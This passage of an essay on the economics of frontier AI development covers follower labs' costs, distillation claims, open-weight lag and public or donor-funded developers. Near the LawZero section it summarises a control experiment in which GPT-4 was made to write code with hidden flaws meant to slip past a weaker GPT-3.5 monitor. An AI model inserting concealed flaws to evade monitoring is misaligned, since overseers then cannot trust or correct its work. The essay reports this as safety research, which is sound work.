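| Research compute | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 86 | 48 |
| Total costs | 314 | 312 |

At these rates MiniMax would spend about $420 million in a year and Z.ai about $620 million. Anthropic's costs in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, 23 times MiniMax's figure and 16 times Z.ai's. Staff accounted for a quarter of MiniMax's combined spending on staff and research compute and 28% of Z.ai's, so hiring fewer people would not have saved either company much.

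Z.ai's costs exceeded its revenue by $285 million in six months, and MiniMax's by $261 million in nine. A follower's research costs much less than a leader's, but a follower also earns much less, so it still needs outside funding to cover its losses.

Denain and Wu used these prospectuses to estimate that final runs took about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. They compared each company's spending over one year with the estimated cost of the models it released in the year starting one quarter later, because developers pay for a model before they release it. A year of final runs cost MiniMax about $32 million and Z.ai about $27 million.

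MiniMax's 23% share for final runs is uncertain because it includes a guess of $5 million to $51 million for one version of Hailuo. Without the video models, the share drops to about 12%, which is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not remove the research behind those models. They put MiniMax's research compute spending at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's table lists $142 million for the last nine of those months alone. One of the two figures must be wrong or cover less. If the nine-month figure is right, the share for final runs was somewhat below 23%.

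MiniMax also reported a low cost in 2025, saying that the reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs and cost $0.53 million. That is about 0.4% of what it spent on research compute that year.

If V3's final run took a similar share of the research compute behind it, between 12% and 23%, the total cost was about $25 million to $45 million. This is only a guess by analogy, and the true figure could well be higher because DeepSeek invented more of its own methods than most followers do.

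### Why following costs less

Developers that trail the leaders start from other people's results. DeepSeek published a method that cuts the memory a model needs for earlier text by about 93%, as well as the recipe for R1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that nearly all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Leading developers benefit from the same papers, but they have fewer papers from anyone ahead of them.

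Followers can also skip many failed experiments. Once a leader's model can do something, followers know that the problem has a solution, and they may learn what kind from rumours or the model's behaviour. The shares spent on final runs offer little evidence of this saving, because Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's and MiniMax's may be too.

The computing needed for a given capability also falls over time. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that it falls fourfold each year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that it falls tenfold. The savings over a few months are easy to overestimate. At the fourfold rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $63 million in four months and $25 million in a year.

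The actual differences look much larger. Epoch AI publishes training compute for some of the models in its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The table pairs closed models, which only their developers can run, with later open-weight models that scored about the same.

| Closed model | Open-weight model | Months later | Compute saved | Saving expected at fourfold a year |
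|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142.2) | 3 | 8 times | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 6 | 11 times | 1.9 times |
| Grok 4 (147.4) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 7 | 86 times | 2.2 times |

Even a tenfold yearly improvement would explain only a 1.8- to 3.6-fold saving. Some of the rest may reflect errors in the estimates, because Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Grok 4 also seems to have used far more computing than its score required. Chinese developers had strong reasons to use less computing, since export controls limited the chips they could buy. Their models may also do better on tests than in ordinary use, and some of the computing behind them may have taken place in other organisations' data centres.

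### Training on the leaders' outputs

A developer can put questions to a leading model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The developer pays for the answers without paying for the research that made them good. The leading companies forbid customers to do this to build competing models.

In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that, during peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek told the referees R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3 had trained on web pages, some of which contain text from other AI models.

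Sun found this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but he noted that other laboratories had tried the recipe and that it seemed good enough to work without OpenAI's examples. This is fairly strong evidence that distillation was unnecessary for R1's reasoning, but weaker evidence about what DeepSeek did, because the company has not published the training data.

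Anthropic later made the more specific accusation that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, more than DeepSeek or another Chinese developer, Moonshot, had taken. DeepSeek's answer about R1 and OpenAI doesn't address this. Anthropic can see its own customers' traffic, so its claim is more credible than a guess from a model's style, but Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. The evidence against Z.ai is much weaker. The testing company Andon Labs found that GLM-5 often introduces itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from the web.

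Thirteen million exchanges with Claude could substantially improve a model, since DeepSeek taught smaller models to reason with only 800,000 examples from its own models. But nobody has shown how much of MiniMax's performance came from Claude, so how much money it saved is unknown.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026, compared with three months in its previous measurement, in October 2025. DeepSeek similarly estimates that V4's reasoning is three to six months behind.

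Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the British government's AI institute put the gap at four to seven months. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

Public tests may overstate how well the followers' models perform, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month gap could be nearly eight months. But people who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host could make those models look worse than they are.

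Open models have still become more useful in practice. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but judge that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

### The price of a place behind the leaders

The four-month average is for the best open-weight model at any given time. Different companies take turns in that position, so a single developer is usually further behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, scored almost exactly the same on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. Z.ai was therefore about eight months behind the leader on a budget of roughly $600 million a year, while Anthropic was spending almost $10 billion.

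That is strong evidence that reaching last year's frontier costs a small fraction of what it takes to set this year's. A developer that doesn't need to lead could do much of its work while trailing the frontier, as Z.ai does, or could download a model instead of training one. A developer that wants to find dangerous abilities before anyone else has them, or to set an example that rivals feel they must match, gets much less from being eight months late. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose missions that depend on leading in this way, and their case for raising billions rests more on that choice than on the price of chips.

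The discount also depends on the leaders releasing models that others can test and learn from. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept their strongest new models internal, followers could find it slower and more expensive to keep up, and the published gap would be a less reliable measure of how far behind they are.

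## Public and donor-funded developers: how far money without investors has gone

Z.ai stays about eight months behind the leaders on roughly $600 million a year. European governments spend more than twice that, about $1.5 billion a year, on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Since governments already fund single laboratories on the scale of a developer that trails the frontier, cost alone can't establish the third step of the capital argument, that donors and governments won't pay. So far, though, the AI projects they have funded are much smaller.

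### Apertus, trained on a public supercomputer

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the language model Apertus in September 2025 together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The centre granted the project computing time on its supercomputer, Alps, which has 10,752 Nvidia chips and also serves other sciences. The developers trained the larger version on up to 4,096 of those chips over several months, according to the paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). The core team had 17 people, all at the two universities.

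The larger version has 70 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and trained on 15 trillion tokens. The six-operations rule gives its training compute:

> 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The team's more detailed estimate is 7% higher. The run took about 6 million chip-hours, which would have cost $12 million at $2 an hour. The team thinks a repeat would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, including interruptions, which would cost about $18 million at the same rate.

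| Model | Who paid | Final training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | Mainly the French state | 3.9 × 10^23 | 0.06 |
| OLMo 2 32B, 2025 | The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | A hedge fund's founder | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.5 |
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | The Swiss state | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Investors | 2.15 × 10^25 | 3.4 |
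| Grok 4, 2025 | Investors | 5 × 10^26 | 79 |

At the Swiss team's speed per chip, all of Alps would need nearly five years to repeat Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI knows of. The gap was already wide in August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4 with about 56 times as much compute as BLOOM, which had been released a month earlier. Since then, the largest public runs have grown 16-fold and the largest known commercial runs 23-fold.

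Using Grok 4 as the benchmark also overstates what a strong model needs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, shared new data on the company's models in December. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) highlights the disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the later training stages. A commenter there guesses that the largest ones used more. Even so, 10^26 FLOP is only 16 times the figure for Apertus. Alps could perform that much computation in about eleven months, or a government could rent the chips for some $180 million. A public budget could therefore cover the final training run for a model close to the frontier, but the research that makes such a run worth doing costs far more.

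### Why Apertus is not a frontier model

DeepSeek-V3 is clearly a stronger model than Apertus, even though Apertus used almost twice as much training compute and about the same number of tokens. A shortage of chips for the final training run therefore can't explain the gap between them.

The two teams made different technical choices. DeepSeek spread V3's knowledge over 671 billion parameters and activated only some of them at a time. The Swiss team listed reasoning and reinforcement learning with checkable answers as future work, eight months after DeepSeek had released R1. That stage had cost DeepSeek $294,000 on top of V3, so money was not the obstacle there either, though a lack of experienced people and time for experiments may have been.

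The Swiss team also had different goals. It left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if they opted out after the page was collected. It used a training method that stops the model from memorising text word for word, and drew about 40% of the data from languages other than English. Apertus is better than a Meta model of the same size at translating between German and six varieties of Romansh, a language with tens of thousands of speakers. Investors would have had little reason to ask for any of this, and a public developer may do badly in a race partly because it spends its budget on work that doesn't help it compete.

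People downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year and found practical uses for it. However, Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. Version 1.5 has since added reasoning and can process more than text. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website, the models compete with the best open ones of equal size. That is a modest standard now that DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters.

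### Olmo and the Allen Institute

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded and funded the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle in 2014. Its Olmo models, like Apertus, are fully open: the institute publishes their training data and code as well as their parameters. The largest have 32 billion parameters and were trained on about 6 trillion tokens, so training Grok 4 took more than 400 times as much compute.

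The computing for Olmo 3 that Morrison and colleagues counted, including failed runs, would cost about $17 million at $2 per chip-hour. That excludes the computing used to generate its training data. With these resources, the institute produced a model close to the best open-weight models of its size, but models of that size were already far from the frontier.

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised the institute $75 million and Nvidia promised $77 million over five years, mostly to build open models for scientists. That is about $30 million a year, enough to build a model like Olmo 3 every year with money left for staff, but about a twentieth of Z.ai's budget. About half of the funding is public, and the rest comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips used to build such models.

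Both projects are valuable because they let researchers trace a model's behaviour back to its training data in a way that no closed model allows. However, they are weak tests of step 3 because neither team asked for a frontier budget.

### LawZero's bet on a weaker but honest model

Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $30 million from donors, including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy (Fortune, 2025). In August, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation without disclosing the amount. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, in The Logic, reports that LawZero's total funding rose only to a little over $35 million.

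Governments then offered about six times as much. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) describes a February 2026 declaration that named LawZero as a possible area for joint work. Seven months later the two countries committed 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$215 million), according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026), though LawZero (2026) writes "up to" that amount. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up computing in Canada with two data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C.

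This is a large sum for AI safety research but small compared with frontier budgets. OpenAI planned to spend that much on compute every day and a half in 2026. In the first half of that year, Anthropic's safety work probably used compute worth more than the whole commitment.

LawZero believes it can manage with less because it is building "Scientist AI", a system that would have no goals of its own and would only make honest predictions about the world. Developers could use it to check what a more powerful AI agent proposes to do and block dangerous actions, which Fortune (2026) describes as an independent layer of oversight. If that works, the overseer has to be trustworthy and good at predicting harm, but it does not have to match the agent at everything. A safety developer could then use a model less capable than those at the frontier, and the first step of the capital argument would not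 apply to it.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2023 Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had GPT-4 write code, sometimes with a deliberate flaw meant to escape detection. Oversight by the weaker GPT-3.5, with a small amount of help from people, made it much harder for GPT-4 to get flawed code through. But GPT-3.5 was only one generation behind. No one knows how far behind an overseer can fall before it can no longer understand the agent's plans, and how much LawZero has to spend depends on that limit. Critics argue that the method may not work in practice, and that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter because frontier models are improving so fast and cost so much to match.

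LawZero has said it is a nonprofit to protect itself from both market and government pressure, Riehl reports. If the full sum arrives, two governments will have supplied about 85% of its money. Governments, like investors, have terms, and Canada's AI minister praised the project as a way to strengthen national AI capacity, which is not quite Bengio's purpose.

### Bengio's call to leave the frontier companies

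On 8 October 2026 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He thinks the companies' leaders face real pressure from shareholders and rivals. But he rejects the defence each of them gives, that someone worse would otherwise build advanced AI first, because in his view no company is ready to build it safely, and neither is the United States or China. He also doubts that regulation will come in time.

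Bengio concedes the main point against his position, that people at the companies have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. Critics can argue from this that someone who leaves Anthropic for LawZero can no longer study the unreleased models that worry Anthropic's own staff, and has no say in whether the company releases them. If the most careful people leave, less worried people will make the company's decisions. Employees can also sway a company's decisions, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

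Whether this outweighs Bengio's case depends on how often safety staff change what a company does, and outsiders see little of that. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and were only trying to make their own part of it safer. If most safety staff feel this way, the companies benefit from their skills and good reputations, while the staff get little influence. But Coxon is only one person, and people who resign are more likely than others to think that staying was useless.

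People outside a company can sometimes get access to its models. The British government's AI institute, which runs on public money and has no product of its own, tests some companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. It can't require companies to take part, and it sees only what they choose to show.

Bengio also writes in the letter that LawZero has a plan to raise billions more but lacks time and people. If he is right, hiring now limits at least one nonprofit more than funding does.

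### Plans for public development at scale

People have proposed a "CERN for AI" since at least 2017, when the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested one in the New York Times. CERN's member states pay in proportion to national income and have one vote each on its council, and CERN publishes its results. The most detailed proposal for an AI equivalent comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and would include allies such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada alongside EU members.

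| Plan | Money | Who would run it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | Participating states | A proposal |
| RAISE, an EU pilot for AI in science | €107 million | European Commission | Launched November 2025 |
| EU AI gigafactories | A €20 billion fund for up to five sites | Consortia of companies and governments | Legal basis agreed in January 2026 |
| National AI Research Resource, US | $2.6 billion over six years, as proposed in 2023 | National Science Foundation | Pilot began in January 2024 |
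| Genesis Mission, US | Mostly existing laboratories and partners' money | Department of Energy | President's order of November 2025 |

The Commission presented RAISE as its CERN for AI. It has about 0.3% of the think tank's budget.

The gigafactories are a more serious attempt, as each would have around 100,000 advanced AI chips. Even if these were no faster than the ones in Alps, one site could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. The EU will pay at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and host governments will pay at least as much as the EU. Private companies are likely to supply most of the money and will expect to use the machines or rent them out. The Commission announced the plan in February 2025 and had 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries by June. But EU governments did not agree on the legal basis until January 2026, so no site could realistically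 be training frontier models yet.

Most of these plans would build computers for many users to share. This suits scientists and start-ups, but it is a poor way to get a frontier model, because a developer needs most of a large cluster for months at a time and somebody has to decide which experiments to run on it. The American pilot also depended heavily on computing donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia.

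In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, whose single goal would be to reach AGI before China. Such a programme would not need investors, but it would continue the race that Bengio and many safety researchers most want to stop.

### Frontier spending beside colliders and moon landings

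Converting old budgets into today's money depends on the price index, so the historical figures here are rough.

| Project | Cost in today's money |
|---|---|
| Building the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest machine | About $8 billion |
| Hardware for AGI, as Sutskever estimated in 2017 | About $13 billion |
| Outside money Anthropic used before customers covered its costs | About $13 billion |
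| The Manhattan Project | About $35 billion |
| OpenAI's planned compute for 2026 | $50 billion |
| The Apollo programme, 1960–1973 | About $300 billion |
| OpenAI's plan for compute and infrastructure to 2030 | $856 billion |

In 2019 frontier AI was cheap compared with public science budgets. DeepMind, probably the most expensive laboratory of the time, spent about £740 million that year, or just under $1 billion, excluding nearly all its compute. The National Science Foundation alone had a budget of $8 billion. Governments had also recently paid for the Large Hadron Collider, and OpenAI's founders expected to need somewhat more than it cost.

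By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were spending on compute at a rate of about $90 billion a year. NASA's budget at its Apollo-era peak in 1966 was about $60 billion in today's money. A large country could still afford to match the two companies. NASA's peak budget was about 0.7% of the American economy, and the same share now would be roughly $230 billion a year. But Congress spent that share to beat the Soviet Union, and was already cutting the budget before anyone had landed on the moon.

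The Gates Foundation, one of the largest in the world, plans to spend about $9 billion in 2026, enough to cover OpenAI's compute for about two months.

### What stood in the way

In 2019 governments could have afforded to fund frontier AI development, and the largest donors probably could have too. Uncertainty about whether AI would work was a better reason to refuse than the cost. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told Hürriyet Daily News that nonprofit money can build big things, but that doubts about AI made early OpenAI a risky investment, whereas investors are now paying for something they know works. This explains why donors might have hesitated, but it is also an argument for public funding, since governments support basic research because private investors find it too uncertain. The simplest explanation for the lack of public money in 2019 is that almost nobody in government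 thought AGI was worth the price of a particle collider, and OpenAI's pitch to officials did little to persuade them.

Speed was a problem at both dates. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008. On that timetable, an AI supercomputer would be several generations out of date before it opened. Governments can move faster when they want to, as Apollo and, on a much smaller scale, LawZero's seven months showed. They would also have to approve larger budgets every year, without the revenue that now lets Anthropic pay for its own research.

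Hiring has become much harder for public and donor-funded developers. OpenAI spent an average of about $140,000 on each employee in 2016, while Anthropic spends an average of $1.3 million a year. American civil servants on the general pay scale earn just under $200,000 at most. Governments can avoid that legal limit by using contractors, which run most of the Department of Energy's laboratories and can pay more. The political problem is harder to solve, because a minister would have to defend paying hundreds of public researchers several times what the head of government earns.

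Donors in 2026 can't fund a developer that has to lead, and governments could but have chosen not to. A developer that can trail by several months still costs less than CERN, but no Western government or group of governments has tried to fund one.

The new possible donors are OpenAI's foundation, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and Anthropic's founders. The foundation and the fund hold shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the founders have pledged to give away most of theirs. Together they could fund a developer like Z.ai for centuries. But all of that wealth is in shares of the two leading companies, so it would shrink if a donor-funded rival took their customers.
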